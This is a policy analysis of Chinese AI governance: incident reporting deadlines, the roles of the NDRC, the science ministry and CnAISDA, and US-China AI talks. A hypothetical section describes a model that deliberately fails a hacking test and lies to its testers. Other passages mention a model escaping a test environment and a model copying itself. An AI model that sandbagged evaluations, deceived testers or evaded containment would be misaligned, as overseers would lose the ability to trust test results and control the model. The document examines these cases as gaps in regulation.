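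Central regulators then quickly restricted OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). This is good evidence that the state can respond to a new AI danger without a special emergency plan. But the case was fairly easy because the agent was already in wide use, its faults were visible, and the regulators were telling state bodies what to do with their own computers.

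A database entry also works best for a fault that someone can repair, such as an agent's careless storage of passwords, which its developer can fix by publishing a patch. When a model tends to deceive people, there may be no faulty line of code to identify, and retraining may only teach it to deceive them more skilfully.

### An agent damages a hospital network

Suppose a hospital in Chengdu uses an AI agent to organize its records. One night the agent misreads an instruction, deletes the prescription database and crashes the network. Staff discover the failure at 2 a.m.

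| Time | If the system is critical infrastructure | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 | Staff disconnect the agent and start emergency procedures | The same |
| 3:00 | Deadline for telling the health authorities and the police | No deadline yet |
| 3:30 | Latest time for the health authorities to tell the CAC and the police ministry, if the incident is major | No deadline yet |
| 6:00 | The hospital adds new information as it emerges | Deadline for telling Sichuan's cyberspace office, if the incident is significant |
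| 7:00 | The same | Latest time for that office to tell the CAC in Beijing, if the incident is major |
| Within 30 days of resolving it | The hospital submits a full report on causes, harm and lessons | The same |

A hospital that belongs directly to the National Health Commission would presumably have two hours to report an incident. The health authorities also have their own 2022 cybersecurity rules for medical institutions, which call for stronger monitoring, warnings and emergency handling.

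This should work well for a large failure. The hospital knows whom to call, the CAC coordinates the technical response, and the health commission can help move patients. If the agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer can suspend it. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own machines, its staff can switch them off.

The rules are less reliable for smaller failures. Suppose the hospital's system is not critical infrastructure, 4,000 patients miss appointments, one dies because doctors cannot see an allergy record, and repairs cost 2 million yuan. The incident reaches none of the numerical thresholds. The hospital might decide that a death makes it significant under the general clause, or it might classify it as a general incident and not report it to the cyberspace office. Yang suggests that cautious organisations report general incidents too, but a hospital worried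 about its reputation might prefer not to.

There is also a gap in the duties of the agent's developer. An outside company that maintains a hospital's systems must tell the hospital about incidents it finds, and the hospital has the main duty to tell the authorities. If 300 other hospitals use the same agent, the incident measures do not clearly require the developer to warn them or the CAC before the agent fails there too. The 2021 rule on reporting software flaws to MIIT within two days might fill this gap, but only if officials treated misreading an instruction as a flaw rather than a poor answer. For an agent used nationwide, that uncertainty could matter more than whether the first hospital has one hour or four to report the incident.

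### A model deceives its testers

Suppose a developer in Beijing is testing an unreleased model. At 10 a.m. on a Monday, its engineers discover that the model deliberately failed a test of hacking ability and then gave a false explanation. The model has not damaged anything or left the test environment.

The four-hour deadline, which would pass at 2 p.m., does not apply because the CAC's definition of an incident requires harm to a network, system or data, and there has been none. The two-day deadline for software flaws would pass on Wednesday morning, but that rule probably doesn't cover the behaviour of an unreleased model either. The company would file later, if it wants to offer the model to the public. The first scheduled procedure that clearly covers the problem may be the next review by the company's own ethics committee, six months or a year away.

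The Emergency Response Law comes closer than the incident measures because its definition of an emergency includes events that *may* cause serious harm to society. But the event must also happen suddenly, require emergency measures and belong to one of four types, such as an accident or a public health event. A lawyer could argue that a deceptive model with strong hacking skills qualifies, but a company is very unlikely to call the police emergency number on that basis.

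TC260's guide doesn't clearly cover this case, because the model has not produced illegal content for a user, leaked data or been attacked. TC260 describes the danger of almost the same behaviour in its 2026 Framework, but a company would find no official channel for reporting it.

A developer could still report voluntarily, and a responsible one might phone somebody it knows at the CAC. However, DLA Piper warns clients that reporting even a minor incident may lead officials to examine the rest of a company's compliance, including its data transfers abroad and whether it obtained users' consent. The promise of lighter penalties applies to incidents covered by the measures, so it would not clearly protect a company that reported a near miss.

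A rule could require developers to report model behaviour like this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to tell the government about certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt. The deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and deception during a test designed to provoke it is excluded. The Californian rule might therefore miss the Beijing case too, depending on how the test worked.

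The August 2026 report that Kimi K3 had got past a British test environment raised a similar problem. No Chinese channel appears to have handled the case publicly, though officials may have spoken to Moonshot privately. Moonshot had no obvious duty to report under the incident measures, because the test ran on someone else's network abroad.

### Using company safety policies to fill the gap

In "Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk", first circulated in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues propose a way to catch such dangers earlier. China already has a four-phase emergency system, but they argue that its rules for AI are weakest in the first two phases, prevention and warning. They would strengthen both phases with frontier safety policies, in which each developer sets its own danger thresholds and responses in advance, much as Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework recommends.

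For example, a company could decide in January that if a model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, the company will keep the model's weights private and let only vetted biologists use it. Writing that rule is the prevention phase. The company then tests each new model at set intervals, which is the monitoring phase. If a model crosses the threshold in June, the company can follow the rule instead of arguing about what to do a week before launch.

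Zhang and colleagues would make CAC approval conditional on having such a policy and passing tests for dangerous capabilities, possibly Shanghai AI Laboratory's. For the later phases, they suggest that companies could cut off internal and public access to a dangerous model, and that firms that rent out computing power could look for signs of a model copying itself and deny it hardware.

The claim that Chinese leaders are already thinking about catastrophe relies partly on the National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI alongside earthquakes and epidemics. This is weak evidence, because the list also includes crop pests, and the plan's own categories of emergency don't include AI. The Framework and Xi's speeches support the claim much better.

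They also see the CAC's filing standard as evidence that regulators are willing to set safety standards based on what a model can do, but its pass marks cover only a chatbot's answers and refusals.

Filing does not cover in-house models and may not cover published weights, so safety policies for those would need another legal basis. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future national law could require such policies, which would work better than filing if the law also covered development.

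It is harder to ensure that companies report dangers in their own models. Zhang and colleagues compare testing models to the China Earthquake Administration's seismic monitoring. But that agency is part of the state and loses nothing by issuing a warning, while a developer that reports a dangerous result may be unable to launch its model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may underreport, and mention that in February 2026 Anthropic, which had published the first such policy in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. They argue that this is a reason to make the policies binding, which is reasonable, but binding rules would also need inspectors who can recognize when a company has chosen a test for convenience rather than quality.

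The deceptive model in Beijing also shows that if a model can hide its hacking ability, it will test below the threshold and the company's planned safeguards will never start. A good policy would therefore start the safeguards whenever a model deceives its testers, and require outside testers to examine the model again.

Developers would also need a government contact for warnings. Zhang and colleagues recommend dedicated channels between developers and the "relevant government authorities" but do not name a Chinese agency to receive the warnings. The CAC would be the natural choice, since it already runs the 12387 line. It could add a category for dangerous test results, with a deadline of days instead of hours and protection for companies that report honestly.

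## The planning and science ministries as coordinators

The NDRC, which plans the economy and has a large say over public money, already coordinates AI policy, so it could in principle decide who receives a developer's warning and what the other agencies do next. The Ministry of Science and Technology did a similar job for AI until about 2020, and now mainly advises the leadership and funds research.

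Coordination means bringing separate agencies to one position. It doesn't require the authority to make them comply or the expertise to judge whether the position is a good one. If the CAC wanted to hold back a new model because it was good at hacking, while MIIT wanted the developer to launch it, a coordinator could call both to a meeting, circulate a compromise and take the dispute to a vice premier. It couldn't order the CAC to refuse the filing, and it wouldn't know which side was right unless somebody had tested the model properly.

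### The evidence that the NDRC coordinates AI policy

Sheehan notes that the leadership never formally announced the NDRC's coordinating role. The firmest evidence for it is the State Council's 2025 policy document behind AI Plus, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which instructs the NDRC to "strengthen overall coordination" of the initiative. On the day the document was released, an NDRC official told Xinhua that the commission would strengthen its leading role.

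| Evidence | Grade | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Plus document of August 2025 | Document | The NDRC coordinates the spread of AI through the economy |
| The NDRC's signature directly after the CAC's on the 2023 generative AI rules and the 2026 agent policy | Document for the signatures, inference for the role | The NDRC had a say in both texts |
| A cross-government working group on AI under an NDRC vice-chair | Hearsay | A standing mechanism may exist |
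| An AI organisation under Huang Ru, inside an office at the NDRC | Second-hand report | The NDRC may have staff for the job |

Singer and Sheehan read the NDRC's second place on the 2023 rules as a sign of influence, but it may simply reflect the State Council's usual listing order. The ministries that signed after the CAC followed that order, which puts the NDRC before education, science, industry and the police. The three signatures on the agent policy also fit it. On the "AI + Manufacturing" plan, MIIT signed first and the office of the cyberspace commission second, presumably because Party bodies precede ministries.

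The fact that the NDRC signed at all is better evidence. It had not signed the CAC's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so by mid-2023 somebody had decided that the economic planners needed a say. Its participation still wasn't automatic, since the March 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content were signed by four other agencies but not the NDRC.

The reports of a working group and of Huang Ru's organisation may describe the same body, since Huang is a vice-chair of the NDRC, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. Asia Society says the NDRC seems to do its AI work through temporary task forces, staffed by people from local planning commissions and other ministries. If so, much of the coordination happens among temporarily assigned staff and leaves few documents.

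A better-documented NDRC tool is the "macro-policy orientation consistency evaluation", in which officials assess how a proposed regulation would affect the economy, and business confidence in particular. Singer and Sheehan link the NDRC's rise to these evaluations, which could easily work against safety rules. If the CAC proposed testing every frontier model for its ability to help create pathogens, an evaluator could estimate what a two-month delay would cost Alibaba or DeepSeek, but the benefit of preventing an epidemic would be much harder to estimate.

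### Whether the coordination covers catastrophic risk

Safety is the last of eight supporting tasks in the AI Plus document. The State Council asked officials to prevent risks from black-box models (whose workings nobody can inspect), hallucinations and algorithmic bias. It also asked for forward-looking assessment and for systems of "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response", the same list the Politburo gave four months earlier. The document does not mention weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control.

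It is reasonable to argue that the NDRC still has the job, because it coordinates the whole initiative, including the warning and response systems, and so has to see that somebody builds them. This is the closest thing to a published assignment for the system that Xi and the Politburo keep asking for, but it has no deadline or named builder. The document also lists only everyday risks, so the NDRC could fulfil the assignment without anyone preparing for a catastrophe.

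Other passages point towards faster development. The State Council wanted better systems for evaluating what models can do, but its stated purpose was to help developers improve their models. The same evaluations could also reveal hacking capabilities if evaluators tested for them. The State Council also wanted to "optimize" security assessment and filing, which could mean stricter tests or less paperwork. It suggested that universities encourage open-source AI by counting students' contributions towards course credits, and the passage on open source contains no warning about releasing a dangerous model.

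NDRC officials have talked about safety more often in 2026, though mostly about its economic and social side. In August 2025, when discussing safety, the official who spoke to Xinhua raised jobs and the structure of industry before monitoring and emergency response. In July 2026, the commission's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, told reporters that China should establish and improve monitoring and emergency response systems and keep AI development under human direction, according to Securities Times. Jiang's stated worry was again the effect on the economy and employment. At the same briefing, the NDRC celebrated more than 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese models, although regulators cannot recall models that have been downloaded.

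The NDRC had published its own *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan* two weeks before, on the day Xi spoke in Shanghai about preventing loss of control. Its safety section proposes sharing information on cyber threats, cooperating in emergencies, preventing misuse and making AI easier to interpret. The plan does not define "misuse", which could cover help with a biological weapon, and it does not include loss of control.

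The fullest statement came on 3 November 2026 from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology. National Business Daily's *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026) reports that Wang promised work on four tasks through 2030: the comprehensive AI law, regulatory sandboxes with plans for containing failures, closer coordination between departments, and protection against AI's effects on society. The harms Wang singled out were job losses, discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of personal data and emotional dependence on chatbots.

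Two of the details matter more for catastrophic risk than that list does: Wang wanted companies to disclose safety risks promptly, and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. If the new law made this a duty and extended it to test results, a developer would have to disclose that a model had deceived its testers. In the newspaper's account, Wang did not specify which agency should receive the reports.

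Wang also wanted regulators to recognise one another's results, so that a company wouldn't have to prove the same thing to both the CAC and MIIT, or repeat a good test for hacking. But regulators could also end up relying on a bad test. For example, if they accepted a CAC filing as proof that a model was safe, they would be relying on a check of political content, even though nobody had checked the model for risks involving weapons and cyberattacks.

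Wang came closer to discussing frontier risk at the same press conference. Caiwen, a financial news service, quotes Wang as saying that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026, and that a Chinese model had recently helped to deal with an international one, which Caiwen does not identify. Wang said no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone, and called for joint work on vulnerability notices, warnings and response. These remarks show that an NDRC official responsible for promoting high technology regards AI incidents as a present problem, which the AI Plus document does not convey.

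### The science ministry's committee and its advice

The science ministry once coordinated AI policy openly. In November 2017 it set up an office with 15 publicly listed member bodies to carry out the national AI plan. After the CAC took over regulation, the ministry influenced safety mainly through its experts.

In 2019 the ministry created the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chairs. That June the committee issued eight principles for responsible AI, including that AI should be safe and controllable. It also called for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI. In September 2021 it published a longer set of ethical norms, including that people should have the right to halt an AI system at any time and that AI should always remain under human control.

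Xi used almost the same phrase about human control in July 2026. The committee may not have been his source, but Sheehan finds that the ministry's expert committees influenced the language of later documents such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The committee deserves some credit for putting the idea into official Chinese texts more than a year before ChatGPT was released. However, its texts are advisory, and it never set a test for whether people can actually halt a particular system.

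The ministry's advice may matter more now than the committee's principles. As the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, it has regular access to the leadership. People in China have told Sheehan that it is meant to be "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House office that advises the American president on science. If AI systems began to speed up their own development, the ministry would be a natural choice to explain to Ding Xuexiang what that meant and how long the government had to prepare. Its advice is confidential, so outsiders don't know whether it has already briefed him on this.

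The science ministry has also represented China at safety meetings abroad. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister and former AI scientist, attended the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. When China and the United States held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese readout listed the science ministry ahead of the NDRC. This reversed the usual order, a small sign that officials thought the science ministry was closer to the subject. For the Paris summit in February 2025, Sheehan names Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who oversees MIIT, as China's representative, while Asia Society mentions a vice-minister of science. Both may have attended, but China's most senior representative no longer came from the science ministry.

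The 2023 reorganisation took other work away from it:

| Work | New home |
|---|---|
| Policy for high-tech industry and science parks | MIIT |
| Science and technology for farming | Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs |
| The national centre for biotechnology development | National Health Commission |

MIIT later also took the lead on AI ethics review. The loss of the biotechnology centre matters most for catastrophic risk. Before 2023, one minister could have asked AI and biotechnology specialists to study together whether models help people make pathogens. Such a study would now involve more than one ministry, and arranging that kind of work is a coordinator's job.

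### The case for each as owner

The NDRC's standing gives it the better claim to the coordinating role. It is formally equal to the other ministries, but Sheehan calls it a "super ministry" because of its talent and its power over funding. It also has ties to three senior leaders: Premier Li Qiang, Ding Xuexiang, and the NDRC's former head, He Lifeng. Other ministries have good reason to listen to it when they need money for a laboratory or approval for a large project.

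The NDRC is much weaker on expertise. Asia Society says it is not primarily a technical agency and that its AI work concerns data centres and industrial policy, not frontier model safety. It also has a strong interest in growth. Three days after the AI Plus document was released, an NDRC official promised more investment in major AI projects (Tan and Ouyang, 2025, *AI set for greater policy support*). The NDRC's follow-up plan for energy, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions*, covers uses of AI from balancing renewable power to replacing miners in dangerous jobs. The NDRC has published no comparable plan for the safety task in AI Plus.

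Defenders of the NDRC could answer that a growth ministry is best placed to uphold a restriction. If the CAC holds back a leading model, MIIT and the developer can complain that censors don't understand technology, but that complaint would be harder to make about economic planners. The NDRC also supervises the National Energy Administration, so an AI-run attack on the power grid would be a problem for it as well as for the police.

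The NDRC also has some practice in weighing security against commerce. It hosts an office, run jointly with the commerce ministry, that reviews foreign investments on national security grounds and can block deals. A similar office for frontier models could commission tests from Shanghai AI Laboratory, hear MIIT's objections and send a recommendation to the CAC. Members of CnAISDA, which people have told Sheehan is under the NDRC, could supply some of the specialists. This design is plausible, but the NDRC would have to want it, and its public statements suggest it sees safety mainly as a condition for getting people to adopt AI.

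The science ministry has nearly the opposite strengths. It knows the researchers and pays for some of their work, but it cannot refuse a filing or fine a developer. It could require safety tests as a condition of its grants, which would cover a state laboratory that trains a model with public money but not a company that pays for its own computing. The ministry is also under pressure to help China end its dependence on foreign technology, so it has its own reasons to favour speed.

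Still, the ministry may be able to act before the regulators can. Dangerous capabilities first appear in research, often long before a company files a product. Good advice at that stage could lead the government to prepare tests, protect model weights or stop a line of work. For loss of control, a warning based on where the research is going could be more useful than the power to remove a finished chatbot from an app store. But the ministry's advice is useful only if someone with power accepts it.

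Ding Xuexiang is best placed to get the two ministries working together. He chairs the science commission, and his government portfolio includes the NDRC, so he could ask the science ministry to judge a danger and the NDRC to get the other ministries to agree on a response. He would not need a new law or agency to do this. But the CAC answers to the cyberspace commission, where Cai Qi has more influence than Ding, so a dispute about holding back a model could still end up with Xi.

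## Who speaks for China abroad on AI safety

Neither the planning ministry nor the science ministry leads China's talks with foreign governments, though Ding Xuexiang could bring the two together at home. Since 2023, the leader of the Chinese side has changed from one major occasion to the next.

| Occasion | Who led for China | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Britain, November 2023 | Wu Zhaohui | Vice-minister of science and technology |
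| Talks with the United States, Geneva, May 2024 | The department for North America and Oceania | Foreign Ministry |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Zhang Guoqing | Vice premier for industry, as Xi's special envoy |
| Founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai, July 2026 | Wang Yi | Foreign minister |
| Talks with the United States, New York, September 2026 | He Lifeng | Vice premier for finance and trade |

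Accounts of the Paris delegation differ, but Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events there, names Zhang as its leader.

CnAISDA, a Chinese organisation that specialises in AI safety, led none of these delegations, although its website gives its purpose as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad, as quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

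### How CnAISDA came about

Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes at the 2023 summit. Other countries followed, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments committed to linking the institutes in a network. China attended both summits but did not join that commitment.

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up publicly in June 2024, at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject and several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic. A month later, the Third Plenum ordered an oversight system for AI *anquan*. Many observers took this as a hint that a testing institute was coming, according to AI Frontiers.

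The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was due to meet for the first time in November 2024, with the Biden administration as host. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety used this to lobby the government. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy then competed to control the new body.

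Some of the competition was visible from outside, as new institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites billed as representing a Chinese institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", five months before anything with that name officially existed.

China missed the deadline. The network met in San Francisco with ten founding members, including Kenya and Singapore, and a few Chinese experts attended some sessions as individuals. DigiChina offers several possible reasons for China's absence: the bureaucracy may have been slow, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or officials may have feared setting up an institute and still not being invited. Sheehan's later account supports the first explanation, but the others could also be true.

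CnAISDA launched on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025. One of Tsinghua University's institutes and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event.

### Why China chose a network

Singer and colleagues think a network let the government avoid choosing one institution over the others. BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and Tsinghua all had some claim to represent China, and each had its own patrons. In a network, all four could do so without any of them having to work for a rival. China could also point to foreign examples, because Canada, France and India had already spread the work of their institutes across existing organisations.

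Geopolitechs was less charitable. It suspected that the form reflected a lack of unified leadership among the research institutions, and that the government either hadn't decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were.

These explanations are fairly compatible. If several agencies wanted the institute and the leadership did not care enough to choose between them, a network was the easiest way to be ready for the Paris summit. It also avoided creating an office that might later ask to test DeepSeek's models before release. The drawback is that the eight institutions share the task but none is required to do it, so the work depends heavily on their volunteering.

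### What CnAISDA consists of

The English name, China AI Safety and Development Association, puts "safety" before "development". The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, reverses that order and literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues suggest that the different order for foreign and Chinese readers was deliberate. "Network" (网络) is also a more accurate description than "association", which implies a formal membership organization.

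At the launch, the website listed eight member institutions:

- BAAI
- CAICT and CCID
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Peking University
- Tsinghua University
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

CCID stands out because it had played only a small part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues guess that it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or represent development interests among the many safety specialists. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance was not on the list, even though its dean, Zeng Yi, is one of CnAISDA's experts.

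Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, as are many of its leading figures. The website listed ten experts, including Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wei Kai of CAICT, but did not explain their roles or name a director. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, has been the main public spokesperson, although the website did not list her.

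Several of these people clearly worry about catastrophe, and their public statements show as much concern as those of the founders of foreign institutes. Yao told the World AI Conference in 2024 that humanity had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that "we are going to be eliminated" if nobody acted. Xue co-wrote an article in *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction.

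In October 2025, CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers. Geopolitechs had found no secretariat or executive body when CnAISDA launched.

CnAISDA's legal status is vague. It is formally outside the government, though some members belong to ministries. Fu has said it has government support, and an NDRC official has publicly confirmed this. Sheehan and others were told it comes under the NDRC. That would make sense for a body that needs agreement among several agencies, but no published document establishes the link or gives the NDRC a duty to supervise it.

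### What CnAISDA has done

CnAISDA's most substantial text is the initiative it presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages. Its six proposals include cooperation against terrorists' use of AI, agreement among scientists on red lines, and help for poorer countries. The initiative gives the United Nations the central role in governance but also calls for safety institutes to talk to one another directly. The call for direct talks was new for China, which usually prefers to discuss such matters at the UN.

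In the English version, CnAISDA proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) of such systems and doesn't mention thresholds. The English wording is more demanding because a threshold is a limit that a developer can cross.

Both versions call for a global ability to curb the spread of dangerous models, which is in tension with the Chinese practice of publishing model weights. In a newspaper article about the launch, Fu defended open-source models against a warning from the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio that releasing very powerful ones could be catastrophic. She conceded that open-source models may be easier to misuse but argued that openness helps people find problems. Neither she nor the initiative explained how anyone would curb the spread of a dangerous model after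 its developer had published it.

At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA hosted well-attended panels with foreign experts. Speakers discussed technical verification (ways for one country to check what another is doing with AI) and the wider risks from AI agents. According to AI Frontiers, many in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time.

The same article reports that the industry alliance's safety commitments reappeared at the conference under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more about frontier risks and international cooperation, and that DeepSeek was missing from this second round. A reader commented below the article that this is misleading. According to the reader, the new text was only the alliance's plan for future work, which companies had not yet had a chance to sign, and DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.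 If so, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

There is little public evidence that CnAISDA has taken on more work in 2026. In mid-2026, Asia Society still described it as a network that does not test models, although several of its members do. Asia Society hoped talks with the United States would push China to concentrate testing in a smaller, more powerful group of those members.

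### The British and American institutes

CnAISDA describes itself as China's equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which have changed their names since 2023. It has little in common with them beyond the subject they work on.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Government organisation | Centre within the Commerce Department's standards agency | Network of existing institutions |
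| Main task | Testing frontier models and researching their risks | Testing frontier models and supporting standards | Representing China abroad and advising the government |
| Resources | £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff in mid-2025 | Its own evaluators, though many people think it needs far more money | No dedicated staff or budget in October 2025 |
| Access to models | Voluntary cooperation from developers, sometimes before release | Voluntary arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI | No published arrangement of its own |
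| Test results | Publishes its own | Published its own until a reported pause in June 2026 | None of its own |
| Power to block a model | None | None | None |

The most important difference is that CAISI's testers have close access to American AI laboratories. Asia Society sees no comparable integration in China, although CnAISDA appears to have good relations with Chinese developers. China's technical institutes also don't seem to have the same ties with biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists. American nuclear weapons laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024 to find out whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. China may run similar tests in secret, but probably not at CnAISDA, because its purpose is to talk to foreigners.

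The foreign institutes have limits too, as the last row of the table shows. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain powerful models before release, mainly for classified tests of hacking ability, but developers can decline.

In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because of their past work as a researcher at Anthropic. Two months later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the order. Even an institute with staff and good access to models can be silenced if politicians distrust it. CnAISDA has less to lose, and its loose structure may protect it from such interference.

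The mismatch makes cooperation harder. A British tester who wants to compare methods for measuring a model's hacking ability needs to speak to an engineer at Shanghai AI Laboratory, and CnAISDA can at most introduce them. The British institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on red teaming. Engagement is harder for Americans because Washington put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, restricting American trade with it. A cautious official might avoid talking to BAAI as a result, although the listing does not forbid it.

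### The Foreign Ministry

The Foreign Ministry formally leads China's AI diplomacy. It published the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, just before the first AI safety summit, and it negotiates texts at the United Nations. The ministry's Department of Arms Control coordinates work on AI, and its head has the title "coordinator for AI affairs" (外交部人工智能事务协调员), according to Sheehan.

The choice of department suggests that the ministry sees AI at least partly as a strategic danger. Arms control officials are used to verification, hotlines and dishonest rivals. They know much less about commercial software, and an agreement on testing models before release would affect companies far more than armies. For that reason, Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach could work for such an agreement.

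The coordinator's authority also seems limited to the ministry. Asia Society writes that the ministry lacks the expertise, rank and budget to direct the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT, the police or the armed forces. If an American negotiator asked China to promise that its developers would test whether new models give help with pathogens, a Chinese diplomat could agree on the wording but would need one of those agencies to make the companies comply.

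The ministry relies on outside scholars for expertise, especially those at Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue Lan is founding dean and Fu Ying is honorary dean. The institute also co-hosted CnAISDA's launch. The diplomats and CnAISDA therefore draw on many of the same people, so they are less likely to contradict each other abroad. A foreign official who meets both may be hearing the same advisers' views from each.

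### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang announced China's support for a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Wang Yi signing for China. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes an independent organisation of governments, based in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and the "beneficial, safe and equitable" development of AI.

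One could argue that this organisation displaces CnAISDA. It has a treaty-like founding text, member states and Xi's personal backing. CnAISDA has none of these, and its website lists a Tsinghua telephone number. The latest edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework names the new organisation as a platform for international cooperation. A foreign government with limited time might reasonably conclude that Beijing now cares more about the Shanghai organisation than about CnAISDA.

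But the two bodies have different jobs. CnAISDA's is to speak for China to foreign safety institutes. The other body is an independent organisation with 29 signatories, and it cannot speak for China, even if China founded and hosts it, because the other 28 have their own positions. Its published aims also lean towards access. The Foreign Ministry has presented it as a response to the needs of developing countries and a way to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. A government that wants help training engineers would go there, while a laboratory that wants to compare tests for self-replication would still go to CnAISDA's members.

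China Daily's account of the agreement mentions neither CnAISDA nor the testing of models. The new organisation could develop a testing role later, and CnAISDA's members would be the obvious people to staff it. For now, it competes with CnAISDA mainly for attention and money. The government talks with the United States challenge CnAISDA more directly, because they cover the risks CnAISDA wanted to discuss and involve people who can commit their governments.

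### The Geneva talks of 2024

The first government dialogue on AI between China and the United States took place in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese readout listed the participants in this order, according to Sheehan:

1. the Foreign Ministry, whose department for North America and Oceania led the delegation
2. the Ministry of Science and Technology
3. the NDRC
4. the CAC
5. MIIT
6. the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a Party body

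The United States sent officials from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China put its North America specialists in charge instead of its arms control department, so it seems to have treated the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States.

The list still covers most of the civilian agencies that deal with AI, but it does not include the intelligence service, the police, the armed forces or any health body. If the Americans had wanted to discuss AI-aided pathogens in detail, the Chinese side would have had no one from the agencies that would have to contain an outbreak.

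That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries as of mid-2026. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society says this was mainly because it was staffed by generalists without technical knowledge or authority over models. That may be part of the reason, but the science ministry, the CAC and MIIT all took part, and a new administration sceptical of AI safety might have dropped a better-staffed channel just as quickly.

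### The dialogue since May 2026

Xi and President Trump agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) thought the talks would give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. Liao Min, a vice-minister of finance, had reportedly helped set up the talks, an early sign that the economic officials would be in charge.

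He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation that met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is a report on trade with one sentence on AI at the end, and it names no Chinese participant other than He.

Four days later, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called He and Bessent the two sides' leads (牵头人) for the AI dialogue, National Business Daily reported. The spokesperson also placed the follow-up work under the existing mechanism for economic and trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

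The main publicly known subject was a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. Reports differ on who proposed it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) and *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describe a joint proposal. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed it to the Chinese, who had not yet said whether they accepted. Stanciuc adds that the two sides kept American chip export controls out of the discussion, which probably made it easier to hold.

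Xi then met Trump in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written on 25 September, said the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. By November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two presidents had agreed in September to create a dialogue and an incident channel. The most likely explanation for the difference is that they announced the plan without signing a detailed text. They did not settle on a name either, as Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and the White House prefers "Super Intelligence".

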